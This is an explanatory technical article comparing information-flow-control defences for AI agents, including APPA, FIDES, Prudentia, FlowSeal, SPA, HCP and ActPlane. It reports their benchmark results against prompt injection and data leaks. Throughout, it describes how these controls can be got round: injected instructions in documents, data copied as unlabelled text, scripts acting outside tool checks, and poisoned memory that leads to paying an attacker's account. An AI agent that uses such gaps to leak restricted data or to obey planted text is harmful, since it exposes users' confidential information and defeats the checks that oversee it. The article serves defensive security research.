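When APPA refuses a call, it gives the agent a list of registered remedies that could make the call possible. The agent might complete a missing step, request approval, run a function that removes sensitive fields, or repeat a read in a child. APPA searches a finite set of remedies, so it can determine whether any combination would work.

Kravchenko and colleagues ran 6,600 episodes with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. They used 24 tasks from AgentThreatBench, an existing set of attacks on agents, and 20 office scenarios of their own, called Bench-Corp. Half the episodes included instructions that encouraged the model to take shortcuts and obey text it found in documents. No attack succeeded in the 1,320 episodes in which APPA's checks were on.

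| Benchmark | Tasks completed without protection | Attacks without protection | Tasks completed with APPA | Attacks with APPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentThreatBench | 83–98% | 12–67% | 64–77% | 0 of 720 |
| Bench-Corp | 88–93% | 30–38% | 87–91% | 0 of 600 |

Across both benchmarks, the completion rate with APPA ranged from 64.2 to 91 percent, depending on the model and instructions. Protection had almost no effect on completion in Bench-Corp but lowered it considerably in AgentThreatBench. Some of that apparent loss came from the scoring, because three tasks that test attacks on an agent's memory usually counted as failures when the agent's correct answer lacked an exact phrase.

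The agent relied on the remedies to complete much of its work. With GPT-5.6 Luna on Bench-Corp, the completion rate fell from 88 percent to 56.5 percent without child branches, and to 35 percent when the agent could not carry out the suggested remedies. No attacks succeeded in either case, so measured security did not depend on the remedies.

Kravchenko and colleagues also tested two configurations of FIDES in Microsoft's Agent Framework. On Bench-Corp, these completed 36 to 46 percent of tasks, and attacks succeeded in 26 to 35 percent of episodes. But the researchers wrote the FIDES policies themselves and left out Bench-Corp's rules about exact recipients, the order of steps and one-time actions. The results therefore reflect those policies more than what FIDES can enforce.

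A smaller test separated justified blocks from needless ones. The agent had to withhold a message from an unauthorised recipient in 30 episodes and deliver one to an authorised recipient in another 30. Both FIDES configurations blocked all 60 messages because their policies did not connect each record to its permitted readers, so their coverage was 100 percent and their precision 50 percent. APPA withheld all 30 unauthorised messages and completed 24 of the 30 authorised deliveries. In the other six, the agent used the wrong tool or paraphrased a required sentence.

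If the 1,320 episodes were independent, zero attacks would imply a true rate below about 0.23 percent with 95 percent confidence. However, the episodes repeat only 44 task designs. If each design counts as one observation, the upper limit is about 7 percent. Kravchenko and colleagues also designed Bench-Corp around APPA's features and wrote accurate policies for its tools. An office with missing or incorrect policies could have more leaks and more blocked work.

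### Planning with the labels in view

The model in FIDES does not know the policies, so it may open a variable unnecessarily and then be unable to finish the task. Prudentia, the design in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, builds on FIDES by showing the model the context label and the policy for each tool. Before it opens a variable, the model is supposed to write a short plan that explains why it needs the contents and lists the tool calls that will follow.

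The model can then open the variable as untrusted or ask the user to endorse it. An endorsement changes the data's label from untrusted to trusted. Suppose a harmless email lists ten jobs for the agent, each requiring a consequential tool call. If the agent opens the email without an endorsement, the context becomes untrusted and Alex has to approve all ten calls, whereas endorsing the email first takes only one decision. When no consequential call will follow, as when Alex only wants to see a link, the agent can open the email without asking him.

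An endorsement also permits more than a single approval does. If Alex overlooks an instruction at the bottom of the email, the agent can act on it without another prompt, whereas separate approvals would give him a chance to notice the strange call. Prudentia has no equivalent for confidentiality, because whether somebody may release private data usually depends on the message and recipient. The user has to approve each call that would release such data.

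The paper measures autonomy by counting the calls that break a policy and therefore need a person. Let τᵢ be the sequence of tool calls that the agent makes for task *i*, and let *v*(τᵢ) be the number of those calls that need a person. For *n* tasks, the completion rate with at most *k* interventions per task is

TCR@*k* = (number of tasks completed with *v*(τᵢ) ≤ *k*) / *n*.

TCR@0 is thus the share of tasks that the agent completes alone. The paper also adds up *v*(τᵢ) over all the completed tasks. With GPT-5 on AgentDojo, the averages over five runs were:

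| Agent | Completed alone | Completed with unlimited help | Interventions on completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, approval for every consequential call | 35% | 72% | 52 |
| Basic with label checks | 43% | 72% | 40 |
| FIDES | 57% | 79% | 41 |
| Prudentia | 73% | 80% | 7 |

The middle rows show that label checks can reduce prompts without reducing completed tasks, because calls that satisfy the policy do not need a person's approval. Prudentia completed slightly more tasks without help than the basic agent did with unlimited help.

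Prudentia's advantage over FIDES depends on the model. With o3-mini and o4-mini, Prudentia completed 59 percent of tasks without intervention, 9 and 6 points more than FIDES, respectively. With the older GPT-4o, Prudentia completed 42.5 percent without intervention and FIDES completed 50 percent. Prudentia also needed 24 interventions, compared with 8 for FIDES. It costs more to run as well. Depending on the environment, an average task with GPT-4o cost 1.5 to 3.3 cents with FIDES and 3.9 to 6.3 cents with Prudentia.

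On WASP, a benchmark for agents that use websites, Prudentia needed no interventions and no attacks succeeded. WASP's user tasks are the easiest case for any design that hides data, because they consist only of posting a comment or voting for a post, so the agent never has to read untrusted text to choose its next step.

The intervention count excludes failed tasks, in which agents often repeated calls that the policy had refused. A real user would see the prompts from those calls too. Excluding failed tasks also makes an agent that fails at difficult tasks appear to need fewer interventions than it does.

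### Robust declassification and approval by a person

Sometimes the agent has to send restricted information to people outside its reader set. A declassification rule determines who or what may authorise the release. Under robust declassification, untrusted data must not trigger it. Microsoft's Teams policy follows this principle. It releases a message outside the reader set without asking the user only if the context is trusted. Costa and colleagues applied a similar rule to outgoing mail in the AgentDojo tests. If Alex asks the agent to send Priya's sales figures to Marco, such a rule treats the release as Alex's decision unless the context contains something untrusted, such as a stranger's email.

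This rule does not protect against the model's own mistakes. In a trusted context, the agent could misunderstand Alex and send Marco the wrong file. The policies in the AgentDojo tests also left a gap, because they checked whether the call was trusted but not whether its arguments were. If a quarantined model summarised a stranger's email together with the sales figures, an injection could influence which figures went into the summary, and the main model's call to send the summary would still count as trusted. Costa and colleagues also describe a stricter rule that requires trusted arguments, which would close this gap but block more messages.

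A person can also approve a release directly. In APPA, the approver can also be a fixed rule or another language model. Each approval applies to one exact call and does not change any label, so Alex would have to approve a second message to Marco separately. The company decides in advance what each approver may allow, such as mail to colleagues but not to outsiders, which limits the damage if the approver makes a mistake.

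Shivakumar and colleagues tie approvals even more closely to the data. In Agenra, an approval names a particular stored result, so the agent needs a new approval even if it produces an identical summary again. The program uses up the approval before it calls the mail tool, so Alex may have to approve the message again if the mail server fails. These rules prevent the agent from reusing an approval for something else, but they produce more prompts.

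Too many prompts can make users approve requests without reading them, which researchers call approval or confirmation fatigue. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* supports this concern with work from other fields, citing Seidling and colleagues' 2011 study of alerts in clinical software and Stanton and colleagues' 2016 article on security fatigue. Kravchenko and colleagues cite Akhawe and Felt's 2013 field study of browser warnings. These studies make fatigue plausible among users of agents, but they don't show how often those users would approve a harmful call.

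The experiments with Prudentia do not measure this either, because no people took part. They assume that a user approves every necessary call in a harmless task and stops every call caused by an attack. The reduction from 52 to 7 prompts with GPT-5 would still help a user with limited attention. If attacks added two prompts, those two would make up 4 percent of the basic agent's prompts and 22 percent of Prudentia's.

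### Functions that remove sensitive content

A sanitiser is a function that takes restricted data and produces a version that more people may read. A company registers it in advance and specifies the label it may accept and the label its output gets. For example, a function might read Nadia's invitation to Alex's salary review, copy only the date and time, and label the copy for the whole team. Marco could then learn when Alex is busy without learning why. APPA uses a sanitiser in a Bench-Corp scenario where the agent has to send the name of a new employee's mentor but nothing else from her personnel file.

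A sanitiser can save a person from repeatedly approving the same kind of release, but somebody has to check that it removes what it should. If Nadia typed "10:00, pay dispute" in the time field, a function that copied the field as text would publish the dispute, while one that accepted only a valid time would reject the entry. The formal verification of part of Agenra proves that the program applies its rules correctly, but not that the sanitiser's output is safe to publish.

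Checking the label on the output doesn't ensure that the agent sends the right thing. In the main example from Shivakumar and colleagues, an agent is allowed to send Alice the public fields of a private report once. A rule that required only that the text be public would let the agent send her any public text instead. Agenra can require that the message come from the sanitiser and that Alice's address come from a designated directory.

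Even then, the agent could run the sanitiser on an attacker's document and send the result, using up the only permitted message. Another rule can require the sanitiser's input to come from the right report. Shivakumar and colleagues show that this rule rejects the attacker's document and still allows all six legitimate orders of the steps.

### A model that checks outgoing text against protected records

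Sanitisers work best when data has fixed fields. For ordinary prose, *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate language model to decide whether a message reveals anything protected. Its design, FlowSeal, starts with a list of sensitive records, each with its owner and permitted recipients. A program outside the agent intercepts every call that writes or shares data, allowing calls to approved recipients and blocking those to recipients on a block list.

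For any other recipient, the program sends the proposed text and the relevant protected records to the checking model. This model does not receive the agent's conversation, so the person asking for information cannot use that conversation to influence its decision. It returns only "SAFE" or "BLOCKED." It is supposed to block any message that quotes, paraphrases, confirms or denies anything in the records.

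Such a check could solve the canteen menu problem, because the checking model could classify "Thursday is fish" as unrelated to the salary review and let the message go to Marco.

In September 2026, Shim and colleagues tested FlowSeal against requests that disguised the disclosure of private data as ordinary work. Between 0 and 3.3 percent of the sensitive items leaked, depending on the test. For one kind of request, the leak rate fell from 52.2 to 0.5 percent. In a smaller test with live Gmail and Notion accounts, nothing leaked, compared with 34.7 percent under an earlier defence. With FlowSeal, the agent completed 72.4 percent of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9 percent for the best of five defences that relied on instructions to the agent. Shim and colleagues did not compare FlowSeal with FIDES.

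FlowSeal's proof of confidentiality does not cover cases in which the checking model wrongly outputs "SAFE." Interception is deterministic, but release still depends on a model's judgement. FlowSeal also does not require a trusted context, so it can release text in a conversation that an outsider is steering. Robust declassification would prevent this.

Shim and colleagues exclude prompt injection from their threat model, so their results do not show what would happen if an attacker planted instructions that the agent copied into an outgoing message, where the checking model would read them. The check also covers only registered records. If neither a person nor an automatic rule registers Alex's salary review, the checking model has nothing to compare with a message that quotes it.

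## Reads and transfers that the labels do not see

A label protects data only if a program checks the label before the agent acts. Priya's sales preview can carry the right reader set, {Alex, Priya}, and still reach Marco if the agent sends it through a tool that no check covers. Suppose an office's labels correctly restrict 95 percent of its sensitive items, and its checks cover 80 percent of the agent's outgoing transfers. If the labeling errors are unrelated to the unchecked transfers, the checks can stop only 0.95 × 0.80 = 76 percent of the disclosures.

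### Tools and recipients outside the checks

According to Microsoft, the label checks in GitHub Copilot's command-line agent still covered only selected tools from GitHub's own server as of June 2026, although the agent attached its context label to every tool call. The checks may cover more tools now.

Suppose Alex connects this agent to GitHub and to a mail server. The agent reads a file from a private repository, so its context is labeled private. If the tool for posting comments is covered, the program can stop the agent from publishing the file on a public issue. But if the agent emails the same file to a supplier, no policy compares the label with the recipient. The call carries the label in a metadata field, which a server that does not use labels can ignore. Old and new software can therefore work together, but no error appears when a label has no effect.

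Besides labeling data, *Agent libOS* keeps a registry of sinks in the software that runs the agent. Each entry sets a trust level and the highest sensitivity that the sink may receive. By default, a sink with no matching entry is untrusted and may receive only data of "normal" sensitivity. The model cannot raise this limit by claiming in a tool argument that an address is trusted.

An unregistered mail server could therefore receive the canteen menu but not a forecast with a higher sensitivity label. Alex could not override this by approving the message, because an approval cannot exceed the sink's maximum. Somebody would have to register the server first, even if it belonged to the company's accountant. The limit also depends on correct labels, so a salary review wrongly marked "normal" would pass.

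A single call can reach several recipients. If a tool posts a message to a channel and also emails it to subscribers, checking only the channel's members misses the subscribers. *Agent libOS* requires the operation to declare every actual recipient as a sink, which works only if the tool's developer knows about all of them. *Agent libOS* does not claim to control what a permitted recipient does with the data afterward.

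### Tools that read and send in one call

For a tool like the one in APPA's tests that reads a ledger and emails it in one call, checking the current context label is not enough. Kravchenko and colleagues instead check the label that the call will produce. If *L* is the current context label and *d*τ is the label that the tool's contract declares for the data it reads, the program checks

*c*τ(*L*) = *L* ⊔ *d*τ.

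Suppose that Alex, Nadia and an outside lawyer may read everything in the context so far, but only Alex and Nadia may read the ledger. The label for the check is

{Alex, Nadia, lawyer} ∩ {Alex, Nadia} = {Alex, Nadia}.

A check against *L* would allow an email to the lawyer. The check against *c*τ(*L*) refuses the call before the tool opens the ledger.

APPA checks the data again when the tool returns it, in case the declaration was wrong. This second check can protect later actions, but it cannot recall an email already sent.

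The advance check can also reduce label creep. If a call would make the context label more restrictive, APPA does not run it until the agent explicitly accepts the restriction. The agent can instead read the data in a child branch.

Checking a whole plan in advance does not necessarily solve the problem. *SPA* verifies all the steps before it runs any of them, but its rule compares a tool's limit only with the labels on its arguments and the circumstances of the call. It joins in the label declared for the tool's output later, when it labels the result. If the ledger tool's only argument were the lawyer's address, the rule would miss the ledger. A developer could avoid this by splitting the tool into one step that reads and another that sends, so that the ledger becomes an argument to the second.

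### Text copied after an authorised read

A label can also disappear between a permitted read and a later transfer. Liu (2026) tested this in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* with HCP, a program that controls agents' tool calls. HCP can store data and give the agent a handle, an identifier that stands for the data, like a FIDES variable. The label is attached to the handle, so HCP checks it when the agent passes the handle directly to another tool. But when the agent reads the contents, it gets plain text without the label.

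In one test, the rules barred personal data from the destination. HCP blocked the transfer when the agent passed the data's handle. But HCP wrote the same data to the same destination when the agent first read the data, which was allowed, and then supplied the text as an ordinary argument. A separately written gateway with the same rules behaved identically.

Both programs blocked all 18 violations in Liu's main scripted test and completed all 25 harmless workflows. That test did not count leaks through the copied-text route, so the programs' perfect scores do not apply to them. A context label would have covered the route within a run.

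A stricter setting, the sealed read, returns a handle for sensitive data instead of the text. This closed the tested route in both programs. But it also stopped the agent from showing the data to a user who was entitled to see it, and it could not stop an agent from sending text it already had from another source.

Liu then ran fixed workflows on real MCP servers under several controls. One was a session budget, which limits where the agent may send anything after it reads a sensitive source. It therefore works much like a context label. These are some of the results:

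| Workflow | Permissions for each call | Session budget | Handles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a secret to a private file allowed to hold it | Completed | Refused | Completed |
| Send an unrelated note after reading a secret | Completed | Refused | Completed |
| Send a secret to a web address | Leaked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Send secret text the agent already had | Leaked | Blocked | Leaked |
| Save a secret that has no label | Leaked | Leaked | Leaked |
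| Save a secret that has the wrong label | Leaked | Leaked | Leaked |

The budget blocked the text that the agent already had, but only because the agent had also read a sensitive source during the session. After such a read, the budget refused every external transfer, including the unrelated note. Handles allowed more harmless work but protected only data that stayed behind the handle. Liu's claim that handles block 100 percent of leaks covers only leaks through the handle, not the fourth row. The workflows were chosen to show how the controls differ, so counting the rows would not give a realistic leak rate.

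### Memory that lasts beyond one request

A context label normally lasts for one run. If the agent saves a note on Monday and opens it in a new run on Tuesday, the program has to restore the note's label along with its text. Otherwise, the default rule determines the note's label.

*SPA* illustrates the danger with an invoice on which an attacker has put their own account number. On Monday, a user asks the agent to fetch the invoice and keep the details. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday." The agent can follow this request exactly and still pay the wrong account, so the attack does not need a hidden instruction.

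For each result it keeps, *SPA* stores the value, its label and a description of what the value represents. On Tuesday, the planning model sees the description but not the account number. It can include a step that retrieves the stored value, and the program gives the retrieved variable *x* the label

λ(*x*) = λ(stored value) ⊔ *pc*,

where *pc* is again the label of the circumstances in which the step runs. The account number is still untrusted, so the program rejects a plan that passes it to a payment tool requiring trusted arguments. An attacker cannot put instructions in the description through the invoice, because the planning model writes the description before any tool fetches the invoice.

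The same rule rejects the payment when the invoice is genuine. To measure such effects, *SPA* splits each of AgentDojo's 97 tasks into two to five successive requests, some of which depend on earlier results. The planning model in these tests was GPT-5.4 nano, and the attacker knew which tools the correct solution would use.

| Test | Label checks | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
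|---|---|---|---|
| One request | Off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| One request | On | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Several requests | Off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Several requests | On | 35.3% | 0.2% |

Making the plan before reading any untrusted text had already stopped almost all attacks, so the label checks had few left to prevent, but they nearly halved the share of completed tasks. With several requests and the checks on, about 45 percent of runs ended because the plan broke a label rule. The 0.2 percent attack success rate includes two runs that the benchmark counted as successful attacks even though the program had rejected the plan.

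These figures are weak evidence of how many delayed attacks through memory the label checks prevent. When the planning model could see the stored values and the checks were off, only 0.6 percent of attacks succeeded. *SPA* acknowledges that the attack mainly targets fresh tool results and only weakly tests data that becomes harmful later. The experiment is better evidence of the checks' drawbacks.

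Hiding the stored values did not stop the agent from reusing them. With the label checks on, later plans retrieved a suitable item in 89.9 percent of the cases where an earlier request had stored one. The rate was 73.4 percent when the count also included cases where the earlier request had stored nothing.

### Shell commands and the programs they start

A shell tool lets an agent run other programs. A check on tool calls covers the command that starts a script, but the script can then open files and contact servers without making another tool call. *Agent libOS* acknowledges that a program its system has allowed to run could use Git with the user's full rights, outside the controls on the system's own Git tools.

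Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, track labels in the Linux kernel, the part of the operating system that handles requests to open files, start programs and connect to servers. Processes (running programs), files and network connections each carry a set of labels. A rule for a file of passwords could work like this:

1. A script opens the file, and the kernel adds the file's label to the script's process.
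2. The script starts another program or writes a second file, which receives the same label.
3. A process with that label tries to connect to an outside server, and the kernel refuses the connection.

The label therefore follows the data even if the agent made only one tool call. A company can load its rules before the agent starts, and the agent can add restrictions but not weaken them. A rule can notify the agent, block an operation or kill the process. Only blocking reliably prevents a disclosure, because ActPlane kills a process only after the operation has happened.

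The tracking adds little time. With 32 rules, it added 1.9 percent to the running time of a replay of an agent's work and 6.5 percent to that of a Linux kernel build. With 100 rules, it added at most 8.4 percent. No rule blocked anything during these measurements, so the figures exclude the time an agent spends recovering from a block.

Zheng and colleagues compared ActPlane with FIDES and two other tool-level methods on 190 recorded coding runs, 114 of which broke a rule. ActPlane detected 77 percent of the violations, while the tool-level methods detected 34 to 40 percent. The difference came mainly from violations inside scripts and other programs. ActPlane wrongly stopped 18 of the 76 runs that broke no rule, and FIDES wrongly stopped 24. In 17 of ActPlane's 18 errors, the language model that translated the written rules had made a rule too broad.

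The test supports the argument that the kernel can observe actions that tool-level checks miss, but it is weak evidence about confidential data. The 38 rules came from a larger collection of instructions for software projects, such as running the tests before saving a change to the shared code. Fewer than 1 percent of the rule clauses in that collection concerned network connections.

A second test used 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks. Without protection, the agent did something unsafe in 106 of them, and ActPlane prevented 78 of those, or 74 percent. It also intervened in 16 percent of the tasks that had been safe without it. If that means 16 percent of the other 255 tasks, or about 41, roughly two thirds of its interventions were in tasks that needed one. The 28 cases it did not prevent included harmful text in messages and files, and changes inside a database or file service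 that the kernel rules did not detect.

Kernel labels are also too coarse to replace the check on Alex's mail. The kernel can detect that a process is connecting to the mail server, but not whether the message is for Priya or Marco. Because the label applies to a whole process, an agent that opens the salary review carries the review's label into unrelated work. Zheng and colleagues suggest starting a fresh process to clear accumulated labels. They also say an agent cannot clear labels set by a higher authority, so a fresh process presumably helps only with labels from the agent's own rules. A company that lets its agent use both a shell and a mailbox would need kernel rules for the shell and reader sets for the mail.

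### No label, a wrong label or an unchecked label

If Marco receives figures he should not see, the message in his inbox does not show what went wrong. The program's log can distinguish three causes, provided it records each label, the rule that assigned it and the result of each check:

| Cause | Example | What the log shows | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | Nobody labelled the notes tool | No label, or one from a permissive default | Bind a label to the source or use a stricter default |
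| Wrong label | Somebody saved the forecast with the press releases | A specific label that includes Marco | Correct the folder or the rule |
| Unchecked label | The mail tool has no policy | A label that excludes Marco, but no check before sending | Add a check for the mail tool |

Fixing one of these causes does not fix the others. In Liu's tests, every control released the secret when the secret's label was missing or wrong, including the controls that blocked it when the label was right. Conversely, better labels would not have prevented the Copilot mail fault.

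According to Microsoft, GitHub's server sends labels only if a developer turns them on, and Copilot's command-line agent uses them only if the developer sets a separate flag. A message can therefore go unprotected because it arrived without a label or because the agent did not check the label. Alex would see the same unprotected message in both cases.

Copied text is harder to diagnose because the original had a label but the text in the outgoing call does not. If the log covers only that call, the source appears to be unlabelled, and a developer might add a binding that already exists. The log therefore has to link the outgoing text to the earlier read. If a script reads and sends data by itself, the operating system has to supply that record.
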